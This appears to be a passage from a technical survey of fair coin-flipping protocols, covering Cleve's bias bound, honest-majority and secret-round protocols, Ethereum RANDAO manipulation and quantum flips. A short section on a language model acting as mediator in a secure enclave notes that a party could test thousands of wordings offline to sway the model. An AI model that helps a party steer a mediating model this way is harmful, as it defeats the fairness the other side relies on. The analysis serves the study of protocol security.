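The theorem is stated for a fixed number of rounds, but its argument also covers protocols of variable length. Suppose honest flips last R rounds on average. At most a quarter of them can last longer than 4R rounds, or the average would be higher than R. So if both agents stop after 4R rounds and use their defaults, they agree with probability at least 3/4, which makes ε at least 1/4. Cleve's argument applied to those 4R rounds gives a bias of at least 1/(64R + 4). This lower bound is about eight times weaker than the one for a fixed number of rounds, but it still shrinks only in inverse proportion to the average number of rounds.

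Cleve's proof also depends on the agents sending their messages in turn rather than simultaneously. On a real network, an agent can wait for the other's message before sending its own, so this condition holds.

The honest agent must always output a bit, even after an obvious abort. Cleve models an abort as sending only zeroes from then on, so the honest program always has input. If B could declare the flip void instead, A's silence would no longer produce a biased bit. But then nobody would have the slot when the ship sails, and a retry would only help A.

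A cheater must also be able to compute its default bit before deciding whether to send its next message. It normally can, because an honest agent needs the same bit if the other side goes silent. Coin flips based on delay functions try to prevent this by making the computation too slow for either agent to finish before the deadline.

Finally, the proof requires a_1 and b_0 to be independent, so the agents cannot start with a shared random bit. If someone outside the dispute gave them a bit that neither could predict or refuse, they would not need the flip, but that person would be a trusted third party. Adding more participants doesn't by itself remove the problem, since Cleve extended the theorem to groups in which half the members cheat.

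### The size and direction of the bias

Cleve wanted to show that the bias can't be made negligible. The number of rounds in an efficient protocol can grow only as a polynomial in the length of its keys, so the bound of 1/(8r + 2) shrinks too slowly to be negligible. To bring it down to 2^−80, the chance of failure that Blum accepted in the test for bad primes, the agents would need about 2^77 rounds, which would take around 240 trillion years at twenty rounds a second.

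*Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) applies the bound to protocols in which a client checks that a remote quantum computer has produced fresh random bits. Many of these protocols need a random seed with at most negligible bias. Two parties that don't trust each other would need exponentially many rounds of coin flipping to generate such a seed, and would use up exponentially many random bits doing so. That would defeat the purpose of the protocol, which is to produce more randomness than it consumes.

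For a dispute over a container slot, the same bound is much less discouraging:

| Rounds | Cleve's lower bound | Value on a $1,000 slot | Largest bias in the majority protocol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 0.0012 | $1.23 | 0.039 |
| 1,001 | 0.00012 | $0.12 | 0.013 |
| 10,001 | 0.000012 | $0.01 | 0.004 |

(The last column leaves out the extra round for the opening message with the locked bits.) If a protocol with 101 rounds reached the lower bound, a company that looked only at who won would need about 650,000 flips to distinguish the bias from luck at two standard errors. The freight agents could tolerate that much bias. The majority protocol's bias is about 32 times the lower bound at 101 rounds and 319 times at 10,001. Cleve listed this gap as an open problem, and no protocol came close to the bound for more than twenty years.

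The theorem also doesn't specify which agent can cheat or in which direction. Half of the 4r cheaters play A and half play B, and each half is split evenly between those aiming for a 0 and those aiming for a 1. The theorem guarantees only that at least one of them succeeds, and it may be one that nobody would want to use.

This is what happens in Blum's flip under the forfeit rule. B's default b_1 always gives B the slot, so the two cheaters that can withhold the opening have biases of 0 and 1/2. These add up to 1/2, as the proof requires, but the cheater with the bias of 1/2 is trying to lose. Cleve's theorem therefore rules out strong fairness for two agents but not Blum's weaker guarantee.

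## 1985 to 2026: trusted third parties and honest majorities

Cleve's theorem for two agents does not rule out fair coin flips in larger groups, because the members who stay can together hold enough information to finish the flip without the one who leaves. By 1985, Broder and Dolev, and separately Awerbuch and colleagues, had described coin-flipping protocols for networks of computers. According to Cleve, the bias in these protocols is negligible if fewer than half of the computers cheat, a condition cryptographers call an honest majority.

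### A flip with one witness

Suppose the freight agents A and B ask a third agent, W, to take part as a witness. Each of the three picks a random bit, and the XOR of all three bits decides who gets the slot. Each party secret-shares its bit instead of announcing it, splitting it into pieces so that any two parties can reconstruct it but no single recipient can.

Say B's bit is 1. B splits it into the pieces 0, 1 and 0, whose XOR is 1. It gives A the second and third pieces, gives W the first and second, and keeps the first and third. A now holds a 1 and a 0, so B's bit is 1 if the missing piece is 0, and 0 if it is 1. Both are equally likely, so A has learned nothing about B's bit. But A and W together hold all three pieces, so they can compute it if they cooperate.

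The flip then runs as follows.

1. Each party publishes a commitment to each of its three pieces, and privately opens two of them to each of the other parties.
2. A party that didn't receive its pieces, or received ones that don't match the commitments, complains publicly. The sender must then publish those pieces, or its bit counts as 0.
3. When all complaints are settled, everyone publishes every piece they hold.

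If A stops sending messages in step 3, B and W already hold all the pieces of A's bit, so they get the same result as if A had stayed. A can also quit earlier, but then it holds only two of the three pieces of each other bit and doesn't know who is winning. In Blum's flip, Bob gets the result only if Alice opens her commitment, and otherwise he outputs a default. Here, B and W can compute the result before A knows it. Lying doesn't help A either, because the others check every piece against its commitment.

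W, like A, can't cheat alone. It can do harm only by sharing its pieces with one of the disputants, whereas a friend who tossed the coin for them could lie about the result.

### How many cheats a group can withstand

The same method works for any number of parties if a majority can reconstruct each bit and no smaller group can. It requires a broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message. Without one, A could send one set of commitments to B and another to W. W could tell B what it received, but B could not tell whether A had sent two versions or W was lying. If the parties have only private lines, a fair flip is possible only when fewer than a third of them cheat. Digital signatures raise the limit back to one half if everyone knows everyone else's public key beforehand, because B and W can then show each other what A signed.

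All of this assumes that messages arrive by a deadline. On a network that can delay messages indefinitely, a party can't tell a slow honest member from a cheat who stays silent, so it has to carry on after hearing from only some of the others. *Subcubic Coin Tossing in Asynchrony without PKI* (Mizrahi and Wattenhofer, 2026) compares coins for such networks. Some of these coins have a small chance of failing to give everyone the same random bit.

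| Network and set-up | Cheats must be fewer than | Parties needed to withstand one cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadlines, with broadcast or known signature keys | 1/2 | 3 |
| Deadlines, private lines only | 1/3 | 4 |
| No deadlines, private lines, no cryptographic assumptions | 1/4 | 5 |
| No deadlines, private lines and hash functions | 1/3 | 4 |
| No deadlines, shares of a signing key handed out in advance | 1/2 | 3 |

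The first two rows give exact limits, and the others describe known protocols. Two freight agents and a witness on the open internet therefore need either deadlines or keys that somebody has already distributed.

### What happens when the witness takes sides

Cleve also proved that no protocol can withstand cheating by half the group, by reducing the problem to two parties. Any coin flip for s parties can be run on two computers, each playing everyone in one half of the group. Messages within a half stay inside one computer, and the rest pass between the two. This is a two-party coin flip, so one of the computers can bias the other's output. The parties that computer plays can therefore bias the other half's output in the original protocol, if they can talk to each other privately.

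If the original has r rounds and c channels, the two computers need at most r·s·c rounds. The two-party theorem then gives a bias of at least ε/(4rsc + 1), where 1/2 + ε is again the chance that honest outputs match.

With three parties, we can put A and W in one "half" and B in the other. The theorem guarantees that either B alone or A and W together can bias the flip. Secret sharing prevents B from doing so alone, so A and W together can. For the protocol above, with four rounds, one public channel and three private ones, the guaranteed bias is 1/386, or about 0.26 percentage points.

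A and W can do far better than that by pooling their pieces as soon as B has sent them out and working out B's bit. A can then choose its own bit so that it always wins. Making all three publish their commitments before anyone sends a piece doesn't prevent this. A can commit to a 1 and wait until it knows B's bit. It keeps the 1 if that wins the slot. If it needs a 0 instead, W complains about a missing piece and A refuses to answer, which makes A's bit count as 0.

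Either way, B would have been better off without a witness. Even a single two-party flip with a fresh coin as the default limits A's chance of winning to 3/4, and the majority protocol with 101 rounds limits it to about 0.54. A single witness helps the two disputants only if it colludes with neither.

Several witnesses make collusion harder. With five, the group has seven members, and A needs three witnesses on its side to reach a majority. If each witness is independently corrupt with probability 0.1, A succeeds about 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% for a single witness. But this improvement depends heavily on the witnesses being independent, and five agents that run on the same company's servers may be little better than one.

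### When every message is public

Secret sharing needs private channels, and commitments need a limit on the cheats' computing power. In 1985, Ben-Or and Linial asked how well a group can flip a coin with neither. In their model, all ℓ parties speak on one public channel. The cheats have unlimited computing power and can wait for the honest messages in each round before sending their own.

The simplest protocol in this model is a vote in which everyone announces a random bit and the majority wins. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parties cheat. Among the other 9,900 bits, one value typically leads by about 100, so the cheaters can often overturn the result by all voting the same way. They get the result they want about 84% of the time, and 300 cheaters would get it 99.9% of the time.

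How many cheating parties a protocol can withstand depends on when the attacker chooses them. If the attacker must choose before the flip begins, some protocols withstand any fixed fraction below one half. If the attacker can choose during the flip, for example by bribing whichever witness turns out to matter, the limit is far lower. Ben-Or and Linial showed that a majority vote among ℓ parties withstands about √ℓ such corruptions, up to logarithmic factors, and conjectured that no protocol does better. Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved the conjecture for any number of rounds in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020).

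The basic version of the attack covers protocols in which each party speaks once and no message sharply lowers the chance of the attacker's preferred result. Before each message, the attacker works out how much the message could change that chance. The larger the typical change, the more likely the attacker is to take over the sender, and it then makes favorable messages somewhat more common. On average, each message raises the chance of the preferred result by a large multiple of the variance that an honest message would have caused. Since the chance can't rise above 1, these variances must add up to very little. The honest messages are therefore too predictable to undo the attacker's gains, and the preferred result almost always occurs.

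The attack is guaranteed to work for only one of the two results. For example, suppose each party announces a 0 with probability 1/ℓ and a 1 otherwise, and the coin comes up 1 only if everyone announces a 1. A single cheat can force a 0, but even ℓ/2 cheats can't raise the chance of a 1 above about 0.61. In a dispute between two agents, this limit doesn't protect the agent who wins on a 1, because the other can still force a 0.

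How many rounds are necessary when the cheats are chosen in advance remained an open question. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (Chattopadhyay, Ringach and colleagues, 2025) considers protocols with k rounds in which each party sends one bit per round. It proves that a coalition of order ℓ/log^(k) ℓ can force some result with probability 0.99, where log^(k) means taking the logarithm k times. To withstand a fixed fraction of cheats, such a protocol therefore needs at least log* ℓ rounds, minus a constant, where log* ℓ is the number of times one must take the logarithm to get down to 1. The best earlier bound was about half that, and the best known protocols, which use longer messages, take log* ℓ rounds plus a constant. The paper also gives a two-round protocol that withstands more cheats than the best known one-round protocol.

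The number of rounds is unlikely to be a problem for a panel of witnesses, since log* of 65,536 is only 4. The √ℓ limit is more worrying, because an attacker could compromise a public vote among 100 witnesses by bribing about ten of them at the right moments. Private channels and commitments raise the limit to nearly half of the witnesses.

### Public randomness beacons

The disputants can also leave the flip entirely to a group of outsiders. A randomness beacon publishes a new random value at regular intervals for anyone to use. A and B could agree at five o'clock that A gets the slot if the value published at six is odd.

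Several organisations can run a beacon together by sharing a signing key, so that any group above a certain size can sign and no smaller group can. At each interval they sign the current round number, and the hash of the signature is the random value. With a suitable signature scheme, each round number has only one valid signature, so the organisations cannot influence the value. If one of them withholds its contribution, the others can produce the same signature without it. The League of Entropy, a group of companies and universities, has operated a beacon of this kind, called drand, since 2019.

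A and B have to trust that no group large enough to sign is working for the other side. Such a group couldn't change the six o'clock value but could compute it at five and tell A whether to propose "odd" or "even". They also have to trust that enough members stay online, or there will be no value at six.

### Ethereum's beacon and the price of withholding

The blockchain Ethereum has its own beacon, RANDAO, which it uses to choose the validators who add new blocks. Validators lock up a deposit, called a stake, and Ethereum picks them in proportion to it. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots to an epoch. The validator chosen for a slot signs the epoch number, and the protocol XORs a hash of the signature into the running random value. Only one signature is valid, so the validator's only choice is whether to publish the block. If it doesn't, the random value stays the same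 and the validator loses the block reward.

A validator that withholds its block aborts just as a party to Blum's coin flip can, and RANDAO has no secret sharing that would let the others fill in the missing signature. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) describes how a validator that controls the last two slots of an epoch can publish both blocks, either one or neither. It can therefore choose among four RANDAO values, each of which gives a different list of validators for a later epoch. A validator that controls the last k slots can choose among 2^k values.

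They calculated how many blocks a validator can win by doing this optimally. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues added a second trick in *Forking the RANDAO* (2025), in which the attacker builds a rival branch of the chain that omits an honest validator's block.

| Share of the stake | Share of blocks by withholding | Share of blocks by withholding and forking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
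| 10% | 10.19% | 10.19% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 20.96% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 32.84% |

These figures assume that all blocks are equally valuable. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) dropped that assumption in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*. In one of their models, a validator gets a bonus for controlling five blocks in a row, because that would let it manipulate prices on an exchange. A validator with 30% of the stake then earns about 10% more than an honest one, compared with 5% when all blocks pay the same. They also found that sufficiently large fines for missing blocks near the end of an epoch make honesty the most profitable strategy again.

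So far, validators don't seem to be withholding blocks to win more slots. Nagy and colleagues examined two years of blocks, from September 2022 to October 2024. Lido, the largest staking pool, had 47,694 chances to withhold, and in 12,883 cases where it published everything, withholding would have won it more blocks. In the 80 epochs where Lido missed a block at the end, it later got 746 slots, slightly fewer than the 752 expected by chance. Lido consists of many separate operators who would have to coordinate, and everyone could see a pattern of missed blocks that benefited it. Neither the need to coordinate nor the visible pattern would deter a validator with a single container slot at stake.

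If A controls the last validator before the agents read the value, it can withhold the block when the result goes against it. As in Blum's flip with a fresh coin, A then wins with probability 3/4. *Native Randomness Sourcing with Looser Guarantees*, a post by the developers of an Ethereum game, gives the median reward for a block in July 2026 as 0.056 ether. Withholding the block forfeits this reward but turns a certain loss into an even chance of winning, so it is profitable whenever the prize is worth more than twice the reward. At $2,500 per ether, that threshold is $280, below the $1,000 that the freight agents' slot is worth.

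A is unlikely to control that validator unless it can choose the moment. Kalinin and Ryan (2021), in *EIP-4399*, the proposal that made RANDAO available to applications, recommend waiting at least four epochs, or about 25 minutes, because nobody knows yet which validators will be on duty then. They also point out that one honest block removes the bias from earlier ones. If A owns a fraction α of the stake and the agents use the last bit of the value, controlling the last k slots in a row gives A a 1 − 2^−(k+1) chance of winning. Averaged over all k, A's bias is α/(4 − 2α), which is 2.6 percentage points for a company with 10% of all stake and 0.25 points for one with 1%. Both are smaller than the bias of the majority protocol with 101 rounds.

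The calculation leaves out two things A could do. It could pay the validator on duty to withhold, and Nagy and colleagues expect a market for such bribes to emerge. If it had a very large stake, it could also prepare in advance. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, found that an attacker can use its control over one epoch to get good positions in the next, and repeat this until it gets the slot it wants. According to *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a forum post about this work, a pool with 28% of the stake could get any given slot 65% of the time, and validators with a combined 33% could do so 99.5% of the time. Waiting four epochs doesn't help much against an attacker of that size.

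The game's developers protect their duels by mixing in a secret that their own matchmaking service has committed to, so a validator can't tell which result it would be withholding. But the service can see the result before it reveals the secret, so the players have to trust it not to withhold the secret. Two agents that rely on RANDAO alone have to trust that the last validator before the value is read isn't working for either of them.

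### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. Intel's SGX is the best-known example. The processor signs the program and its output together, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for, so that someone far away can check what ran. This is called attestation. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) proved that a fair two-party coin flip is possible even if only one of the parties has such a processor.

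The processor also needs a clock that its owner can't tamper with. Suppose A has the processor. B sends the processor's enclave a fresh encryption key and waits ten seconds for a reply. The enclave tosses a coin, encrypts the result with B's key and gives it to A to pass on. It doesn't show A the result until ten seconds after B's key arrived. If A blocks the message, B tosses its own coin. A gains nothing by blocking, because it had to decide before it knew the result. B can't gain by going silent either, because A still gets the result from the enclave.

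Without the clock, A could tell the enclave that the ten seconds were up, see the result and then decide whether to pass it on. The enclave could require a receipt from B before showing A the result, but then B would see it first and could withhold the receipt. Pass and colleagues proved that fair computation of arbitrary functions requires both parties to have a secure processor with a trusted clock.

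A and B have to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys safe and to build a chip that works as promised. B takes the larger risk, because the chip sits in A's building. Pass and colleagues note that SGX doesn't protect against an attacker who measures timing or power consumption. If A can read the coin early this way, it can again choose whether to pass the result on or block it.

### A language model as mediator

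An enclave can run any program, including a language model. Some writers on cooperation have suggested using a model in an enclave as a mediator between rivals, such as AI companies that would all like to slow down but don't want to reveal how far along they are. Each side would inspect the model's instructions and send it a confidential position, encrypted. The model would look for an agreement that everyone could accept, and report either the terms or only that there was no such agreement. So far this is an untested sketch.

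The parties would have to trust the hardware as before, and also the model's judgement. Attestation proves which model and instructions ran, but not that they treat both sides alike. If A has a copy of the model, it can test thousands of wordings of its position offline and submit the one that works best. The agents could check for a simple preference for one side by running the mediator twice, swapping their names the second time, but this wouldn't catch a model that is swayed by A's wording under either name.

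Before the agents flip for the container slot, a model could help judge whether their claims are close enough to equal for a fair coin. A could submit its evidence without showing it to B, and the model could suggest odds of, say, 60 to 40. The toss itself needs only a few lines of ordinary code in the same enclave, and both agents can read all the code before agreeing to it.

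## 1986 to 2021: how small the bias can be made

After 1986, cryptographers knew that a coin flip with r rounds has a bias of at least 1/(8r + 2), but their best protocol, the majority protocol, had a bias of about 1/√(2πr). Reducing the bias to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 160,000 rounds with the majority protocol, while Cleve's bound would allow as few as 125. This gap meant that either a better protocol or a better attack remained to be found. In 1993, Cleve and Impagliazzo found a better attack, and for sixteen years 1/√r seemed to be the best anyone could do.

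### Why 1/√r looked like a barrier

The attack tracks X, the chance that the flip will end in a 1, given the messages so far. In the version Haitner and colleagues use, there is at least a 1 in 20 chance that one or more of the flip's r messages will change X by 1/(4√r) or more.

Suppose A wins on a 1 and is about to send a message that will lower X from 0.50 to 0.45. A has computed the message, so it knows this before B does. B's default output depends only on the messages exchanged so far and on B's private coin tosses, which, given those messages, are independent of what A is about to send. The unsent message therefore doesn't change the probability that the default is a 1. In a good protocol that probability is close to 0.50, because A could exploit any large gap between X and B's default by aborting as soon as the gap appeared. So A aborts, and has about a 0.50 chance of the slot instead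 of 0.45.

However, A has to compute X, which might require opening B's commitments. Cleve and Impagliazzo gave their attacker unlimited computing power but allowed it only to abort, never to lie. Moran and colleagues point out that commitments are trivial under these rules, because an agent that never lies can commit by choosing its bit and sending the words "I am committed". The 1993 bound therefore covers every protocol that uses commitments only as sealed boxes, including the majority protocol.

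### A secret round

Moran, Naor and Segev got past the barrier in 2009 with a protocol in which neither agent knows when the result is decided. The protocol is easiest to explain with a dealer, a trusted third party that the agents later replace.

1. The dealer picks a secret round i* from 1 to r, each with equal probability, and a fair bit c, which will be the result.
2. For each round i, it prepares a bit a_i for A and a bit b_i for B. Before round i*, all these bits are random and independent. From round i* onwards, they all equal c.
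3. It splits every bit into two random shares whose XOR is the bit, and gives each agent one share.
4. In round i, B sends its share of a_i, which lets A compute a_i. A then sends its share of b_i, and B computes b_i.
5. If one agent aborts, the other outputs the last bit it computed, or a fresh coin if it has none. If nobody aborts, both output their last bit, which is c.

With six rounds, i* = 4 and c = 0, the bits might look like this:

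| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B's bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wins on a 1, so it has lost this flip. If A aborted in round 4 after seeing its 0, B would output its bit from round 3, which is a 1, and A would get the slot. But A can't tell the 0 in round 4 from the 0 in round 2, and if it aborts in round 2, B outputs a 0.

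Suppose A aborts in round 1 if its first bit is 0. This happens half the time, and B then tosses a fresh coin, which gives A the slot with probability 1/2. The other half of the time, A's first bit is 1 and A plays to the end. With probability 1/r, round 1 was the secret round and A has won. Otherwise the bit was unrelated to c, which is still a fair coin. A's overall chance when its first bit is 1 is therefore 1/r + (1 − 1/r)/2 = 1/2 + 1/(2r). The average of the two cases is 1/2 + 1/(4r), so A gains 1/(4r) over a fair toss. With 100 rounds, that is 0.25 percentage points, or $2.50 on a $1,000 slot.

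A can do better by aborting at the first 0 in any round. The possibility that i* = 2 then adds 1/(8r) to its gain, i* = 3 adds 1/(16r), and so on. Each amount is half the one before because A reaches the secret round only if all its earlier bits were 1s. Including the 1/(4r) from i* = 1, the total gain is (1 − 2^−r)/(2r), or 0.5 percentage points with 100 rounds.

No strategy gains A more than 1/(2r). If A aborts before round i*, it replaces one fair coin that it knows nothing about with another. If it aborts after round i*, B already has c. Aborting in round i* replaces c with an independent bit, which changes the result half the time. But A sees only fair, independent bits up to and including that round, so whatever rule it follows, it aborts in exactly that round with probability at most 1/r. A can eventually tell from a long run of 0s that it has lost, but by then B has the same 0s.

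Only A can cheat in this version, because it always learns its bit first. In the full protocol, the dealer prepares 2r pairs of bits and picks i* from among them. A learns its bit first in the odd-numbered pairs, and B in the even-numbered ones. Each message can carry two shares, so this takes only r + 1 rounds. A now gains only if i* is odd, which halves the bias. Moran and colleagues prove that the bias is at most 1/(4r − k), where the constant k accounts for the setup rounds.

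That is about twice Cleve's lower bound, and nobody has closed the gap. In Cleve's proof, the chance that the two agents' default outputs match has to rise from 1/2 to 1 during the flip. The random choice of i* spreads this rise evenly, so each message contributes about 1/(4r), and each of the two cheaters that could withhold it gets a bias of 1/(8r). Those cheaters consider aborting at only one point, but a cheater that watches every round gets twice that bias.

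Here is how many rounds each protocol needs, leaving out the set-up:

| Bias | Majority protocol | Secret round | Minimum under Cleve's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percentage point | 1,600 | 25 | 13 |
| 0.1 points | 160,000 | 250 | 125 |
| 0.01 points | 16 million | 2,500 | 1,250 |

At twenty rounds a second, reducing the bias to 0.1 points takes 12.5 seconds instead of more than two hours. The dealer can also roughly halve the average flip's length by adding a marker right after round i*, so that the agents stop there and keep the previous bit.

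The method also works for weighted coins, with a smaller bias. For a coin that favors one agent with probability p, Moran and colleagues' general theorem bounds the bias at about p(1 − p)/r over r rounds. For a coin weighted nine to one, that is 0.09 percentage points with 100 rounds.

### Replacing the dealer

The agents have no trusted third party, so they replace the dealer with a secure two-party computation, a protocol that computes the shares from random numbers supplied by both agents and gives each agent only its own shares. This protocol doesn't have to be fair. If A receives its shares and quits before B gets any, B tosses a coin. A gains nothing by quitting, because its shares are random bits that reveal nothing about c or i*.

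The computation also attaches a tag to every share, and the receiver checks the tag with a secret key. If A sends a false share, B notices and treats it as an abort. Even an agent with unlimited computing power can forge a tag only by a lucky guess.

Oblivious transfer is needed only at this stage. Any computation on bits can be built from XORs and multiplications. XORs are easy on shared bits, because each agent can XOR its own shares. Multiplying a bit x that only A knows by a bit y that only B knows requires an oblivious transfer. A picks a random bit m and offers two messages, m and m XOR x. B takes the first if y = 0 and the second if y = 1, and so receives m XOR xy. A's m and B's message are shares of the product, and neither agent has learned the other's bit. General methods of this kind are slow for large computations, and Moran and colleagues listed finding a faster set-up as an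 open problem.

An agent that could break the oblivious transfer and recover the other's secrets could bias the coin by far more than 1/(4r). Suppose A knows i*, c and all of B's bits in advance in the simplified protocol. If c = 0, A waits for a round before i* in which B's bit is 1, then goes silent. With 100 rounds, A gets the slot about 99% of the time.

### What a smaller bias requires

The majority protocol needs only one-way functions, while the secret-round protocol needs oblivious transfer, which is a stronger assumption. Whether the smaller bias requires oblivious transfer is still open, but several results suggest that it does.

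Haitner and colleagues studied flips whose number of rounds, r, is fixed and doesn't grow with the length of the keys. They showed that if such a flip has a bias below 1/(25,600√r), then key agreement is possible, at least for infinitely many key lengths. In key agreement, two parties who exchange only public messages agree on a secret bit that no efficient eavesdropper can guess. Haitner and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 25,600. Moran and colleagues' bias of 1/(4r) is below the threshold only when the flip has more than about 41 million rounds, so the theorem doesn't apply to their flip with 250 rounds.

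The aim of the proof is to make the 1993 attack efficient. The cheat replaces X with a forecaster, an algorithm that reads the public messages and estimates what each agent would output by default. The attack works if, given the forecasts, B's default output is unrelated to A's next message. If the two are related in a way that no efficient observer can work out from the messages, then A and B share a secret, which can be used to build key agreement. For example, in the secret-round protocol, both agents hold c from round i* onwards, while an eavesdropper sees only random-looking shares.

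The remaining results concern protocols that use a cryptographic tool as a black box, meaning that they give it inputs and read its outputs but don't use its internal workings. Most known constructions are of this kind. In 2020, Maji and Wang proved in *Black-box use of One-way Functions is Useless for Optimal Fair Coin-Tossing* that a protocol which uses only one-way functions in this way has a bias of at least order 1/√r. They model the one-way function as a truly random function that both agents can query. The cheating agent makes every query that the other agent has probably made. Once it knows those answers, the two agents share almost no hidden information, and an attack like the one from 1993 works. The result also covers collision-resistant hash functions. The majority protocol is therefore the best possible with these tools, up to a constant factor.

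The following year, *Computational Hardness of Optimal Fair Computation* extended this to public-key encryption. It also covers the case where the agents have a device that computes some function f of their private inputs and gives both of them the answer, but lets a cheat see it first and withhold it from the other. If the agents can build oblivious transfer from the device, they can reduce the bias to order 1/r. Otherwise it stays at order 1/√r, even if they also have public-key encryption. Some functions can be used to build commitments but still don't improve on order 1/√r.

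None of this proves that oblivious transfer is necessary, because a protocol could exploit the internal structure of a particular encryption scheme. The distinction also matters less in practice, because several widely used encryption schemes give the freight agents oblivious transfer without any unusual assumption. A scheme does so if it lets someone create a valid public key without learning the matching private key. B can then send A two public keys while holding the private key to only one. A encrypts one message under each, and B can read just one of them. This assumes that B creates the keys honestly, which the agents need further checks to enforce.

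### Three or more parties

When a flip relies on an honest majority, a single witness W who colludes with A can give A complete control of the result. A protocol that limits the bias even when A and W collude would protect B better, but the secret-round method doesn't extend to three parties.

If one of the three quits, the other two have to finish with a two-party flip, so each pair needs shares prepared for it. A and W together hold both sets of shares for the flip they would run if B quit, and they can combine them at any time. Before round i*, the bits in that flip are a mixture of 0s and 1s. From round i* onwards, they must all equal c, since otherwise A and W could abort one after the other to get rid of an unwanted result. A and W can therefore recognise the secret round as soon as they have their shares for it. If they don't like c, one of them quits before B learns it, and adding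 rounds doesn't reduce their bias.

Haitner and Tsfadia (2017), in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol*, improved the default outputs of the earlier majority protocol, in which no single toss has much influence on the result. In their two-party version, before each toss becomes known, each agent receives a private default bit that is 1 with exactly the probability that 1 will win the majority once that toss is counted. An agent therefore gains nothing by aborting after the toss, because the other agent's default already takes the toss into account.

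A can still abort when it sees its own default bit, but it learns little about the toss from a single bit. With 101 tosses, the first toss moves the chance of a 1 from 0.50 to about 0.54 or 0.46. If A's first default bit is a 0, A can infer only that the chance has dropped to about 0.497. In general, the gain from an abort is roughly the square of what it was before, which reduces the bias from 1/√r to 1/r. The protocol also tosses many more coins in early rounds than in late ones, so that the last toss alone doesn't decide the result when the count is close.

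With three parties, the default is a pair of shares that the remaining two can use to run a flip with the right odds. The bias is then at most of order (log r)³/r, whether one party cheats or two. A 2014 version gave a bound of (log r)²/r, but its proof contained an error.

*Fair Coin Flipping* (Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues, 2022) improved the three-party bound and extended the method to larger groups. When someone quits, the others need to know the current odds to carry on, but if the cheats knew those odds exactly, they could work out the next toss. The protocol therefore shares out a slightly wrong value. If the error is too small, the cheats learn too much about the toss, but if it is too large, they can gain by quitting when they see that it is against them. The best compromise gets worse with each additional party.

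| Parties | Cheats | Best known bias, up to constant factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1/r |
| 3 | 2 | √(log r)/r |
| 4 | 3 | √(log r)/r^(2/3) |
| Any fixed number | Fewer than 2/3 of the parties | 1/r |
| Any fixed number | Fewer than 3/4 of the parties | (log r)³/r |
| t | All but one | t/√r (majority protocol) |

Beimel, Omri and Orlov proved the 2/3 result, and Alon and Omri proved the 3/4 result. The 2/3 result could be useful to the freight agents. If they bring in three witnesses and A corrupts two of them, three of the five parties are cheating. A would then control a flip that relies on an honest majority, but could bias a flip under the 2/3 result only by order 1/r. The four-party result is purely theoretical because Buchbinder and colleagues' theorem, as stated, covers t parties only if t is at most half of log log r, which for four parties means at least 2^256 rounds.

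For very large groups, the majority protocol is close to the best possible. Beimel and colleagues proved that if the number of parties is at least some fixed power of r, such as r^(1/100), the cheats can always get a bias of order 1/√r, apart from logarithmic factors. Their attack is a version of the 1993 one that doesn't need unlimited computing power. The cheats control everyone except one honest party, and they can average their own default outputs to estimate what that party would output. They add random noise to the estimate before deciding whether to abort, because otherwise they might tend to abort just when the honest party's default differs from theirs.

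### Flipping with quantum messages

Quantum messages can give the agents some protection even against a cheat with unlimited computing power. Ambainis described a simple example in *A New Protocol and Lower Bounds for Quantum Coin Flipping*.

Alice has a particle with three distinguishable states, 0, 1 and 2. To commit to the bit a = 0, she prepares an equal superposition of states 0 and 1, and to commit to a = 1, an equal superposition of states 0 and 2. In both cases, she randomly chooses a plus or minus sign for the second state in the superposition. She sends Bob the particle, and he replies with a random bit b. Alice then reveals a and the sign, Bob measures the particle to check whether it is in the state she described, and the result of the coin flip is a XOR b.

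If Bob measures the particle early, he finds state 0 half the time and learns nothing about a; otherwise he finds 1 or 2 and knows a. He can therefore get the result he wants with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Alice can cheat by sending a superposition of all three states that passes either test with probability 3/4. The bias is 1/4 whichever party cheats, however much computing power that party has.

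In practice, some particles get lost on the way to Bob, which gives him another way to cheat. If he measures early and finds state 0, he can claim that nothing arrived and ask for another particle. He repeats this until he finds a 1 or a 2, and then always wins. Protocols for optical fibre therefore need states that no measurement can tell apart with certainty. According to *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), a review of theory and experiments, most experiments deal with losses by having the receiver report when it detected a particle.

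Ambainis's bias of 0.25 is close to 0.207, Kitaev's lower bound for quantum coin flips that limit bias in both directions. The bound comes from the inequality w_A·w_B ≥ 1/2, which also underlies Haitner and Omri's classical result, but Kitaev didn't need to assume that one-way functions don't exist. Chailloux and Kerenidis's 2009 protocol gets arbitrarily close to the bound.

Quantum cryptographers usually let an honest party that catches a cheat declare the flip void, which the freight agents can't do. Kitaev's bound still applies to them, since having to output a bit only makes the task harder, but the bias in Chailloux and Kerenidis's protocol might be larger for them. They can still get the bias close to 1/4 by running a weakly fair flip and letting the winner toss an ordinary coin. A cheat wins the first flip about half the time and then picks the result. If it loses, or wins but refuses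 to announce a result, the other agent tosses the coin, so the cheat's chance of getting the result it wants is at most about 3/4. Against opponents with ordinary computers, the bias of the classical secret-round protocol falls below 0.207 within a few rounds and keeps shrinking with more rounds.

Software can learn to cheat at coin flipping by trial and error. In *Quantum Agents for Algorithmic Discovery*, Kerenidis and Cherrat (2025) trained simulated quantum agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for the outcomes of the protocol. The agents matched the best known cheating strategies for strong coin flips after less than ten minutes of training on standard hardware. The examples were small, with only a few quantum bits (qubits), and researchers already knew the answers.

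### Weakly fair quantum flips

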